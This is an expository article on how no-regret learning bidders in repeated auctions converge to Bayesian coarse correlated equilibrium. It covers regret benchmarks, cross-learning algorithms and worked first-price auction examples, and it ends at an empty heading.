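# No-regret bidders in repeated auctions and convergence to Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium

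## Repeated auctions, private values and regret

A repeated auction is a sequence of auctions in which the same bidders compete under the same rules. Online advertising is the largest example. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) note in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* that firms compete for the same keyword so often that a new auction may take place every millisecond. Software places most of the bids and adjusts them based on what earlier bids earned.

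Economists have usually predicted bids by solving for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only their own. Bidders who learn from experience instead try bids, see what those bids earn, and shift towards the ones that did well. Their behaviour can be predicted under a modest assumption called no-regret, which means that in the long run a bidder earns at least about as much as any single fixed bid would have earned. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, proved that if bidders meet this condition separately for every value they may hold, the record of their play approaches the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria. Their theorem extends an older one about bidders whose values never change, and most of the mechanism is already present in that simpler case.

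### Auction formats and Bayes-Nash equilibrium

In each auction, n bidders compete for one item. Bidder i values the item at v_i, and all bidders submit sealed bids at the same time. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so it earns v_i minus that bid, and everyone else earns zero. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays its own bid. Bidders tied for the highest bid have equal chances of winning.

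Under independent private values, each bidder draws its value from its own distribution, independently of the others, and can judge an outcome knowing only that value. F denotes the distribution of value profiles. A strategy s_i gives a bid for every value bidder i might have. In a second-price auction, a bidder can do no better than bid its value, because its bid decides only whether it wins, not the price it pays. In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its value earns nothing even when it wins, so it has to bid less, and how much less depends on what the others do.

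A Bayes-Nash equilibrium settles that dependence by requiring all the strategies to be best replies at once. Each bidder chooses its strategy independently, and for every bidder i, every value v_i and every alternative bid a,

E( u_i(s(v); v_i) | v_i ) ≥ E( u_i(a, s_-i(v_-i); v_i) | v_i ),

where u_i is bidder i's payoff, the subscript −i means "everyone except i", and the expectation runs over the others' values.

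Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, work out the standard case of two bidders in a first-price auction with values uniform between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bidder bids half its value. To check this, suppose bidder 2 does so, which makes its bids uniform between 0 and 1/2. If bidder 1 has value v_1 and bids b in that range, it wins with probability 2b and earns (v_1 − b) · 2b on average. The derivative, 2v_1 − 4b, is zero at b = v_1/2, so bidder 1's best reply is also to bid half its value. This is the only equilibrium, and the bidder with the higher value always wins. With n such bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to (n − 1)/n of the value.

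The equilibrium becomes more complicated if bidder 2's value is instead uniform between 0 and 2. Closed formulas still exist, but they involve square roots. Bidder 1, now the weaker bidder, bids more aggressively than bidder 2. Bidder 1 with value 1 bids 2/3, while bidder 2 with value 1.5 bids about 0.57 and loses the item despite valuing it more. For most other pairs of distributions, there is no formula. Restricting bids and values to a finite grid, as real auctions do, can also add equilibria. Ahunbay and Bichler (2024) point out in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* that the grid version of an auction with a unique equilibrium may have several.

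### Doubts about equilibrium as a forecast

Outside the special cases, finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can be hard even when every distribution is known. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) showed that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bidders hold differing beliefs about each other's values. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but no known method finds one in reasonable time in every instance. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved the same for correlated values, even with only three possible bids.

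Neither result covers independent private values with a commonly known distribution F. Chen and colleagues describe the complexity of that setting as wide open. They also review an efficient approximation scheme for a version with continuous values, discrete bids and ordinary tie-breaking. The computational objection is therefore weaker for these auctions than for games in general.

A stronger reason for doubt is that learners may never move towards the equilibrium, even if it can be computed. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, report that seven decades of attempts have produced no learning process with efficiently computable steps that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that for some games no such process can exist, efficient or not. Biggar and colleagues observe, however, that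 the proof needs a game with coincidences in its payoffs and a demanding definition of convergence.

Failure of this kind also occurs in very small auctions. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) studies a first-price auction with two bidders, each of whom has value 1 with probability 1/3 and value 0 otherwise, and can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. In the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. The bidders instead follow fictitious play, always choosing the best reply to the rival's past bid frequencies. If the rival has mostly bid 0.1, the best reply is 0.2, and against 0.2 it is 0.3. A rival who mostly bids 0.3 cannot be outbid and can be tied only by bidding 0.3, so the best reply drops back to 0.1 and the cycle repeats. A small departure from the equilibrium grows about sixfold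 with each early cycle, and the frequencies eventually settle into a permanent cycle around the equilibrium.

One weakness of fictitious play is that an opponent who anticipates it can make it perform badly forever. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that the bids of persistent bidders in real advertising auctions also cycle, as they can under fictitious play, and do not look like equilibrium play.

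### External regret and how to keep it small

External regret measures learning without reference to any equilibrium. Suppose for now that bidder i's value stays fixed, and write b^t for the profile of bids in round t. After T rounds its external regret is

R_i(T) = max over a in A_i of Σ_t ( u_i(a, b_-i^t; v_i) − u_i(b^t; v_i) ),

where A_i is its finite set of bids. In words, it is the extra amount the bidder would have earned from the best single bid, chosen with hindsight and used in every round. The comparison keeps the rivals' bids as they were, even though rivals who learn would have responded to a different bid. A bidder has no regret if R_i(T)/T is at most zero in the limit. The figure can be negative, because a bidder who varies its bids cleverly may beat every fixed one.

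No deterministic rule can guarantee vanishing average regret against every sequence of payoffs. In Hartline's argument, an adversary who can foresee the rule's choice gives that choice a payoff of 0 and every other choice a payoff of 1. The rule earns nothing over T rounds, but it picked some choice in at most half of them, and making that choice every round would have earned at least T/2. So a bidder who wants this guarantee has to randomise.

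Multiplicative weights is the best-known way to do it. The bidder gives each of its K bids a weight of 1 and picks a learning rate ε between 0 and 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and h, each round then goes as follows:

1. The bidder draws a bid at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. After the auction it works out what each of the K bids would have earned against the rivals' actual bids.
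3. It multiplies the weight of each bid by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is the payoff that bid would have had.

Suppose a bidder with value 1 can bid 0, 0.25 or 0.5, the rival bids 0.4, and ε = 1. Only 0.5 would have won, for a payoff of 0.5, so its weight grows to 2^0.5, about 1.41, while the other weights stay at 1. In the next round the bidder chooses 0.5 with probability 0.41 and each of the others with probability 0.29. Bids that would have done well keep becoming more likely, but one lucky round does not rule out the other bids.

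If OPT is the total payoff of the best fixed bid, the rule's expected total is at least (1 − ε) OPT − (h/ε) ln K. Since OPT is at most hT, the expected regret, or shortfall from OPT, is at most εhT + (h/ε) ln K. A large ε increases the first term because the bidder overreacts to noise, while a small ε increases the second because the bidder learns slowly. Setting ε = √(ln K / T) makes the two terms equal and bounds expected regret by 2h√(T ln K), or an average of 2h√(ln K / T) per round. With bids in whole cents from 0 to 1 and h = 1, the per-round bound is about 0.043 after ten thousand rounds and 0.0043 after a million.

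Step 2 requires a lot of information. Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2019), in *No-Regret Learning from Partially Observed Data in Repeated Auctions*, call full knowledge of the rivals' bids unrealistic. A bidder who sees only its own payoff can still use the method by estimating the missing payoffs. Its regret then grows like √(KT log K), which is much worse than with full information when there are many possible bids, but regret per round still goes to zero. Real bidders often know more than their own payoff but less than all the rivals' bids. For instance, a loser in a first-price auction can infer that any lower bid would also have lost.

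Some empirical evidence supports no-regret as a description of how bidders behave. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) cites studies of large advertising data sets in which bids were largely consistent with this description.

### From small regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Keep all values fixed and let σ be a joint distribution over profiles of bids. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE, if for every bidder i and every fixed bid a

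E_σ( u_i(b; v_i) ) ≥ E_σ( u_i(a, b_-i; v_i) ).

A CCE can be described using a mediator who draws a bid profile from σ and privately tells each bidder its bid. Before hearing it, each bidder must choose whether to follow the mediator or commit to one bid of its own. In a CCE, following is at least as good. The bids in σ may depend on one another, but if they are independent, the CCE is a Nash equilibrium.

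Now let σ^T be the empirical distribution of play, which with fixed values is just the share of the first T rounds in which each profile of bids occurred. An average over rounds is the same thing as an expectation under σ^T. For every bid a, then,

E_σ^T( u_i(a, b_-i; v_i) − u_i(b; v_i) ) = (1/T) Σ_t ( u_i(a, b_-i^t; v_i) − u_i(b^t; v_i) ).

The largest value of the right-hand side over all a is R_i(T)/T. Bidder i's average regret is therefore the amount by which the worst of i's CCE inequalities fails. If it is negative, all of them hold strictly. If every bidder's average regret is at most 0.01, no bidder could gain more than 0.01 per round by committing to a fixed bid against the recorded play.

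Convergence follows because the game is finite. Suppose the record stayed at least some fixed distance from the CCE set at infinitely many times T. Distributions over finitely many profiles form a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of those records would converge. The inequalities are linear in σ, and their slack is at most zero in the limit, so the limit would be a CCE. But it would also lie at a positive distance from every CCE, a contradiction. Hartline and colleagues credit this complete-information theorem to Blum and co-authors.

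Under the theorem, the bids themselves can keep changing forever. Hartline gives the example of two players in a variant of rock-paper-scissors who each keep responding to the other's last move. They repeatedly cycle through the same six pairs of moves, while the record settles at one sixth for each pair. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves similar behavior in zero-sum games for a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights, with almost every path returning arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The record need not settle on one distribution either, because the theorem guarantees only that its distance to the CCE set shrinks to zero. If the set is large, the record can keep drifting inside it.

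### Four common bids

An example from Kolumbus and Nisan shows how large the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be. Two bidders, each with value 1, compete in a first-price auction. They always submit the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 equally often. The average price is (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4 = 0.4575. Each bidder wins half the time, so each earns (1 − 0.4575)/2, or about 0.271 per round.

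The only fixed bids worth considering are those just above one of the four levels, since anything higher pays more without winning more often.

| Fixed bid just above | Share of rounds won | Payoff when winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.270 |
| 0.64 | 3/4 | 0.36 | 0.270 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.270 |

All of them are below 0.271, so this is a CCE and both bidders have slightly negative regret. It is far from a Nash equilibrium, in which competition would push the price to about 1. A bidder who knew that the common bid in the current round was 0.46 could bid 0.47 and nearly double its payoff. External regret doesn't measure this gain, because it is calculated by comparing the bidder's payoff with the payoff from bidding 0.47 in every round, including rounds when the item was selling for nothing and rounds when 0.47 would have lost.

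Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, extended the same idea to continuous bids. Both bidders submit the same random bid, which is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)), for x from 0 to 1 − 1/e. A fixed bid of x then earns (1 − x) times that probability, which is 1/e for every x in that range, the same as each bidder already earns. Expected revenue is 1 − 2/e, about 0.26. Feldman and colleagues proved that no CCE of a first-price auction with fixed values, for any number of bidders, gives the seller a smaller fraction of the second-highest value.

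Learners can produce such a record. In Kolumbus and Nisan's construction, two programs run through the agreed bids on a schedule, and each switches to a standard no-regret rule if the other departs from it. Both programs satisfy the no-regret condition against any opponent. However, their schedules must match, which seems a lot to expect of separately written software. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated two multiplicative-weights bidders with value 1, the bids rose very slowly to about 1. The no-regret condition by itself allows both the agreed bids and this rise to about 1.

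## Regret measured separately for each value

Bidder i draws a new private value v_i^t in each round t, and a bid that suits one value can lose money at another. When a bidder's value never changes, external regret compares the bidder's results with those of a single bid used in every round. This comparison extends to changing values in at least three ways, each of which counts different mistakes.

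### Three benchmarks

The simplest extension still uses one bid for all rounds, whatever the value was. External regret is then

R_i^ext(T) = max over a in A_i of Σ_t ( u_i(a, b_-i^t; v_i^t) − u_i(b^t; v_i^t) ).

A more demanding comparison uses a strategy, which may prescribe a different bid for each value. Call the result total regret:

R_i^tot(T) = max over s_i of Σ_t ( u_i(s_i(v_i^t), b_-i^t; v_i^t) − u_i(b^t; v_i^t) ).

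Per-type regret splits the rounds by value and gives one number for each v in V_i:

R_i(T; v) = max over a in A_i of Σ_{t: v_i^t = v} ( u_i(a, b_-i^t; v) − u_i(b^t; v) ).

A strategy can set the bid for each value separately, so the best strategy in hindsight uses the best bid for each value, and total regret equals the sum of the per-type regrets. External regret is never larger than total regret, because using the same bid at every value is also a strategy.

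The theorem of Hartline and colleagues requires R_i(T; v)/T to be at most zero in the limit for every value v. Ahunbay and Bichler use the same condition and evaluate a change of bid only after the bidder knows its value. In *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, Fujii (2023) describes two readings of a Bayesian game that correspond to the two stricter benchmarks. In the strategic form, each bidder is one player who picks a whole strategy and cares about its payoff averaged over values, which corresponds to total regret. In the agent normal form, each value of each bidder is a separate player with its own payoff, which corresponds to per-type regret. The two readings also lead to different sets of equilibria.

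### Mistakes that the weaker benchmarks miss

Suppose the highest rival bid in a first-price auction is always 0.45, the bidder can bid in tenths, and its value is 1 or 0.4 equally often. It bids 0.5 in every round. It earns 0.5 when its value is 1 and overpays by 0.1 when its value is 0.4, so its average payoff is 0.2. Any lower fixed bid would never win and would earn nothing, while a fixed bid of 0.6 would earn only 0.1 on average. So 0.5 is the best single bid, and external regret is zero.

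The bidder still makes an obvious mistake when its value is 0.4, because it could bid 0.4 or less. External regret doesn't count this mistake, because a single bid low enough to avoid the loss at value 0.4 would also give up the profit at value 1. Total regret counts it by comparing the bidder with the best strategy, which bids 0.5 at value 1 and loses the auction on purpose at value 0.4. That strategy earns an average of 0.25 per round, so total regret is 0.05 per round.

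A weakness of total regret is that a negative term in the sum can cancel a positive one. Suppose the values and bids are the same as before, but the highest rival bid alternates between 0.05 and 0.85. With value 1, the bidder has noticed the pattern and bids 0.1 or 0.9 as needed, so it always wins at the lowest possible price. With value 0.4, it bids 0.2 every time, though 0.1 would win just as often.

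| Value | The bidder's bids | Average payoff | Best fixed bid | Payoff from that bid | Regret per round at this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 in turn | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 | always 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Total regret is zero because the two values are equally common. But when its value is 0.4, the bidder earns a third less than it could, and this could continue forever. The loss shows up only when regret is measured separately for each value.

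Such cancellation is possible only if the bidder does better than every fixed bid at some value, which requires partly predicting its rivals' bids. If the highest rival bid were drawn independently from the same distribution in every round, nobody could beat the best fixed bid in the long run. No per-type regret could then stay negative, so if the total were zero, every per-type regret would be zero too. But when rivals learn, their bids cycle and drift in ways a bidder may partly predict, so the two conditions differ in repeated auctions.

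### One learner per value

A bidder can satisfy the per-type condition by running a separate copy of a no-regret rule for each value. When it draws value v, it bids using the copy for v and updates only that copy's weights. Because the value is fixed within each copy, the earlier guarantee for multiplicative weights applies directly. With K possible bids and payoffs that span a range of h, a copy used in T_v rounds has expected regret of at most 2h√(T_v ln K). The bidder does not know T_v in advance, but it can restart each copy with a smaller learning rate whenever that copy's count of rounds doubles, which raises the bound only by a constant factor.

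The T_v add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are equal. Total regret is therefore at most

Σ_v 2h√(T_v ln K) ≤ 2h√(|V_i| T ln K).

In the earlier example with bids in whole cents and a million rounds, having ten equally likely values raises the bound from 0.0043 to 0.0136 per round, a factor of √10.

Multiplicative weights bids with the same probabilities whether it runs a separate copy for each value or a single copy that treats each strategy as one choice. In the single copy, the weight of a strategy is a product with one factor per value, so the chance of bidding a at value v is exactly the same as in a separate copy for v with the same learning rate. The single copy therefore has small per-type regret too. Separate copies are the practical way to run the algorithm because, as Fujii points out, the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number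 of values. Here it is 101^10, or about 10^20.

None of this requires the bidder to know the distribution F of value profiles or anything about its rivals' values. Hartline and colleagues make the same point and add that a payoff averaged over several auctions in the same period is enough feedback, which suits advertising markets that report results in batches. A Bayes-Nash bidder, by contrast, must know how its rivals' values are distributed to work out a best reply.

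In *Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning*, Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues (2018) report that bidders who see only their own payoffs and run a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each value have total regret of about √(|V_i| K T), ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate if each round gives information about only one bid at one value.

Learning is slowest for rare values. Suppose a value comes up once in a thousand rounds. After a million rounds, its copy has acted about a thousand times, and with full information its regret bound is still 0.14 per appearance. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 185,000 appearances, or 185 million rounds. Averaged over all million rounds, the same regret is at most 0.00014 per round, and the theorem requires this average to vanish. In the limit the distinction makes no difference, since every value with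 positive probability keeps coming up. But over any realistic period, a bidder can nearly meet the condition while still bidding badly at values it seldom has.

### Using one result at every value

Running a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each value wastes information, because the result of a bid at one value also shows what that bid would have earned at other values. Suppose a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.5 and wins. It earns 0.1, but it also knows the same bid would have earned 0.4 at value 0.9 and lost 0.1 at value 0.4. If it had lost, the bid would have earned nothing at any value. Balseiro and colleagues call this cross-learning. A bidder's payoff is its value times the chance of winning, minus its payment, so a bidder that knows whether it won and what it paid can recalculate the payoff for any other value. A batch report that gives only an average payoff may not be enough,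 because the bidder may be unable to work out how often it won and how much it paid.

Suppose values 1 and 0.4 are equally likely, and the current copies choose a bid of 0.5 with probability 0.8 at value 1 and 0.02 at value 0.4. Without cross-learning, the copy for 0.4 receives the result of that bid in one round out of a hundred. With cross-learning, it receives the result in 41 rounds out of a hundred, and the value is 1 in 40 of those rounds.

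Results that arrive at different rates for different bids need reweighting. Write p(a|v) for the probability that the copy for v chooses bid a. The algorithm divides each observed payoff by q(a), the probability of playing a before the bidder draws its value:

q(a) = Σ_v Pr(v) p(a|v).

This makes the estimate correct on average for every bid and every value. It also removes the number of values from the regret bound, and a short calculation explains why. The bound grows with the variance of the estimates, which contributes a term of at most

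Σ_v Pr(v) Σ_a p(a|v) / (probability of observing the payoff of a at v).

With separate copies, the denominator is Pr(v) p(a|v), so each pair of a value and a bid contributes 1 and the sum is |V_i| K. With cross-learning, the denominator is q(a). For each bid, the numerators summed over all values also equal q(a), so each bid contributes 1 and the sum is K. Total regret falls to about √(KT), regardless of the number of values.

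Balseiro and colleagues state this bound for total regret, but their proof bounds the regret at each value before averaging. Since q(a) is at least Pr(v) p(a|v), a single value's share of the variance term is also at most K. Low regret at one value therefore cannot offset a large regret at another, so the algorithm also meets the per-type condition.

### Values drawn and values that might have been drawn

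The cross-learning bound uses a slightly different measure, ex ante regret, which compares the bidder with the best strategy on average over the values it might have drawn in each round. The definitions above use ex post regret, where the comparison is with the best strategy for the values the bidder actually drew. The two differ because when a value comes up only a few times, some bid will look excellent in hindsight merely because it happened to fit those rounds.

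Balseiro and colleagues give an extreme example with two choices and so many values that none is likely to come up twice. For each round and each value, a coin toss decides which choice pays 1 and which pays 0. The best strategy in hindsight earns T, while no learner can earn more than T/2 in expectation. Ex post regret therefore grows in proportion to T, even with cross-learning. But with finitely many values and independent draws, each value recurs often enough for the luck to average out. The gap between the two measures, divided by T, then goes to zero, so either measure can be used for results about the limit.

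The ex ante measure also shows how much a bidder gains from seeing the highest rival bid after each first-price auction. The bidder can then calculate the payoff of every bid at every value, so all the copies can update in every round. The copy for a value that comes up once in a thousand rounds learns as fast as the others, and total ex ante regret is at most 2h√(T ln K), which doesn't depend on the number of values.

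In *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, Zhao (2026) obtains a bound of the same order with one learner instead of |V_i| copies. The learner divides the bidder's possible values, from lowest to highest, into one share for each bid. With possible bids of 0, 0.5 and 1 and shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the lower half of values bid 0, the next 30% bid 0.5 and the top 20% bid 1. A no-regret rule then adjusts the shares. Limiting the bidder to strategies that never decrease with value does not lower the best payoff it can achieve, because a higher bid raises the expected payment by the same amount at every value, while the extra chance of winning is worth more when the value is higher. The bidder must know its own value distribution, and the guarantee covers total regret, so it does not by itself establish the per-type condition.

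### When bidders do not know their own value distribution

The weights q(a) also depend on the bidder's own value distribution. Few bidders know it exactly, and when they do not, the regret bound of Balseiro and colleagues rises to about K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions*, Schneider and Zimmert (2024) identify two problems with using the frequencies of past values instead. First, q(a) is in a denominator, so a small error in it can badly distort the estimated payoff of a rare bid. Second, the current bidding probabilities depend on past values, so those values are not a fresh sample for estimating how often the bidder will play each bid.

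The algorithm divides the rounds into blocks. At the end of each block, it saves a snapshot of its bidding probabilities for use two blocks later. During the block in between, it uses new values to estimate how often it would choose each bid under the snapshot. When the snapshot comes into use, the algorithm still bids according to its latest probabilities, but it discards some results at random so that the chance of using a result for each bid stays fixed at half that bid's probability in the snapshot. The regret is again about √(KT), which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors even with a single value.

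That rate assumes a fixed set of bids. If the bidder can bid any amount between 0 and 1 and learns only whether it won, it has to restrict itself to a grid of K bids. The grid adds up to T/K regret from lost precision and about √(KT) from learning. These are equal when K = T^(1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means 100 bids spaced about 0.01 apart. Running a separate copy of the algorithm for each value gives regret of order T^(3/4), even with the best grid.

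Balseiro and colleagues show that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable, even for a bidder whose value is always 1. Such a bidder earns 1 − b if its bid b wins. It is in the same position as a seller who posts a price of 1 − b without knowing what buyers will pay, and earlier work on pricing had established the lower bound for that seller.

### Which feedback helps

If the seller announces the winning bid, a losing bidder learns the highest rival bid, while a winner learns only that no rival bid more than it did. Either way, the bidder can work out what every higher bid would have earned. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback* (Huang and Huang, 2025) combines this learning across bids with learning across values. Its regret bound is about √(αT), where α is the size of the largest set of bids none of which reveals the result of another. With announced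 winning bids, the lower of any two bids reveals the result of the higher, so α is 1. Regret is then about √T and depends only logarithmically on the numbers of bids and values. Huang and Huang also formalised their main theorem in the proof checker Lean, in more than 100,000 lines of code.

The table gives the order of ex ante total regret in a first-price auction, leaving out logarithms.

| What the bidder sees | Separate copies | With cross-learning |
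|---|---|---|
| Whether it won | √(\|V_i\| K T) | √(KT) |
| The winning bid | √(\|V_i\| T) | √T |
| The highest rival bid | √(\|V_i\| T) | √T |

Cross-learning works only if rivals' bids do not depend on the bidder's value, which independent private values guarantee. If an advertiser tends to value a user highly exactly when its competitors do, it learns little from a win at a low value about what would have happened at a high one. Balseiro and colleagues note that with arbitrary correlation, a bidder can do no better than run a separate copy of the algorithm for each value. When the correlation is milder, the bidder can share results, but only among similar values. With r groups of values and sharing only within each group, regret is about √(rKT).

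Balseiro and colleagues tested how much the independence assumption matters on 10 million consecutive auctions from a large advertising exchange. They removed one bidder whose values they knew, put their algorithms in its place and replayed the auctions in batches of 100,000. The correlation between that bidder's values and the highest rival bid was about 0.4, so the assumption was clearly false. Even so, both cross-learning algorithms had much lower regret than the versions with separate copies. This is encouraging, but the replay kept rivals' bids fixed, so it can't show how rivals would have responded to the new bidder.

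The theory is similarly limited, because Schneider and Zimmert, and Huang and Huang, assume an adversary who fixes the payoffs before the first round. Rivals who are also learning respond to the bidder's earlier bids, so these fast rates do not automatically apply to an auction in which everyone learns. Separate copies of multiplicative weights that see the highest rival bid have slower rates, but their guarantee holds even against rivals who react to every past bid.

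## What a Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium is

When values never change and every bidder has small external regret, the empirical distribution of play is close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Hartline and colleagues extend this result to changing values by rewriting the auction as a larger game in which each player has one fixed value. The coarse correlated equilibria of the larger game are the Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria (BCCE) of the original auction.

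### The agent normal form

The larger game, called the agent normal form, has a separate player for each possible value of each bidder. The player for bidder i's value w chooses the bid that bidder i submits whenever its value is w. In each round, every bidder's value is drawn according to F. The players for those values take part in the auction, and the rest earn nothing. Hartline and colleagues also describe this as n populations of bidders, with one random member of each population taking part in every auction.

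An outcome of this game lists a bid for every value of every bidder, which is the same thing as a profile of strategies. A coarse correlated equilibrium of the game is therefore a distribution σ over strategy profiles. It is a BCCE of the auction if, for every bidder i, every value w in V_i and every bid a in A_i,

E( u_i(s(v); v_i) | v_i = w ) ≥ E( u_i(a, s_-i(v_-i); v_i) | v_i = w ),

where s comes from σ and v comes independently from F. So a bidder who has just learned its value, but not which bid σ prescribes this time, cannot gain by committing to a bid of its own.

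The condition for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is almost the same, except that bidders choose their strategies independently, while σ may correlate them. If the strategies are independent, a BCCE is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The rivals' bids are then unrelated to the bidder's own, so at each value the bidder can earn no more than its best fixed bid would, and the inequality requires it to earn at least that much.

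Hartline and colleagues define payoffs in the larger game per round, which multiplies both sides by the probability of value w. Ahunbay and Bichler define them per appearance of the value, as above. Both definitions give the same BCCE, but the choice matters for approximate equilibria at rare values, as it does for regret.

### An auction with two values and three bids

Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction. Each has value 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, independently of the other, and can bid 0, 0.4 or 0.5. The agent normal form has four players with three bids each, so there are 3^4 = 81 strategy profiles. A BCCE must satisfy twelve inequalities, one for each combination of bidder, value and fixed bid.

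Let σ choose between two of the 81 profiles. With probability 1/4, both bidders use a quiet strategy and bid 0 at either value. With probability 3/4, both use a competitive strategy and bid 0.5 at value 1 and 0 at value 0.4. A bidder with value 1 then earns an average of

1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4) = 0.406.

Under the quiet profile, it wins half the time and pays nothing. Under the competitive profile, it always beats a rival with value 0.4, beats a rival with value 1 half the time, and pays 0.5 whenever it wins.

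If the bidder committed to 0.4 instead, it would always win under the quiet profile, but under the competitive one it would win only against a rival with value 0.4:

1/4 · 0.6 + 3/4 · 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.375.

The two bidders are in the same position, so six comparisons cover all twelve inequalities.

| Value | Payoff under σ | Fixed bid of 0 | Fixed bid of 0.4 | Fixed bid of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
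| 1 | 0.406 | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.081 |

No fixed bid does better than σ at either value, so σ is a BCCE. The competitive profile is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium on its own, but the quiet profile is not, because a bidder with value 1 could bid 0.4 and earn 0.6 instead of 0.5. If that bidder always bid 0.4, they would earn 0.1 more under the quiet profile but 0.075 less under the competitive one. The expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain as long as the quiet profile has a probability of at most 3/7.

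### What a bid can depend on

In a BCCE, the draw of strategies is independent of the values. A bidder's bid can therefore depend on its own value and on the shared draw, but not on a rival's value. In the example, two bidders with value 1 always bid the same amount, so their bids are perfectly correlated. But a bidder with value 1 bids 0.5 with probability 3/4 whether its rival has value 1 or 0.4.

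Another rule passes all the fixed-bid comparisons but is not a BCCE. Under this rule, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.5 if its rival also has value 1 and 0.4 if the rival has value 0.4. A bidder with value 0.4 always bids 0. The rule passes the comparisons because a bidder with value 1 earns 0.425, while its best fixed bid would earn 0.375. It is not a BCCE because a bidder's strategy cannot depend on its rival's value, which the bidder does not know.

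The rule violates conditional independence, which requires a bidder's bid to be independent of its rivals' values once its own value is known. Every distribution over strategies has this property, but Fujii shows that some distributions with the property cannot be produced by any distribution over strategies. In auction terms, his example has two bidders, each with a low or a high value, and two possible bids, 0 and 0.4. When both values are high, one bidder bids 0 and the other bids 0.4, with each equally likely to be the higher bidder. For the other three combinations of values, both bid 0 or both bid 0.4, with equal probability. Each bidder is therefore equally likely to bid 0 or 0.4 whatever the rival's value, so conditional independence holds.

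Now try to produce this pattern with strategies. If the bids match for all three of the other combinations, then

s_1(low) = s_2(low), s_1(low) = s_2(high), s_1(high) = s_2(low).

Together these equations imply s_1(high) = s_2(high), so the bids also match when both values are high, but they should differ in that case. Every strategy profile, and every mixture of profiles, breaks the pattern for at least one combination of values.

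Fujii calls the exact requirement strategy representability. He proves that a rule assigning a distribution of bids to each value profile meets it if and only if the rule is a mixture of rules under which each bidder chooses its bid independently, given its own value. Learning bidders meet the requirement because in each round they bid based on their own values and experience, without knowing the others' current values, and the record of play is an average over such rounds.

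### Averaging the comparison over values

The BCCE inequalities match per-type regret, while total regret matches the coarse correlated equilibrium of the strategic form, which Fujii also defines. This equilibrium is also a distribution over strategy profiles, but a bidder compares its average payoff over all values with the average payoff of one fixed strategy.

Every BCCE is also a strategic-form coarse correlated equilibrium, because averaging the BCCE inequalities over the probabilities of the values gives the strategic-form inequality. The converse is false, as Fujii's counterexample shows. Player 1 has two equally likely types. The first type earns 0 and could earn 0.5 by switching to its other action. The second type always earns 1 because its action varies with player 2's, while either fixed action would earn it 0.5. Player 1 therefore earns 0.5 on average, the same as with the best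 fixed strategy. The first type's gain from switching is offset by the second type's loss, as can also happen in total regret.

The two players' types in Fujii's counterexample are perfectly correlated, but the counterexample does not depend on this. The same numbers arise if player 2 has only one type, as long as player 1's first type would earn 0.5 from the other action whatever player 2 did.

For ordinary correlated equilibria, where players hear a recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, the containment is reversed. In the strategic form, a player hears the recommended actions for all its types and may learn something from those for its other types. Fujii gives an example in which player 1 has two types and earns 1 if its action matches player 2's, and 0 otherwise. The mediator recommends the same action to both types when player 2 is about to play its first action, and different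 actions when player 2 is about to play its second. If player 1 hears only the recommendation for its actual type, it learns nothing about player 2's action and earns 1/2 on average, but if it hears both, it can work out that action and always earn 1. This problem cannot arise under a coarse definition because players commit before hearing any recommendation.

### Letting bids depend on all the values

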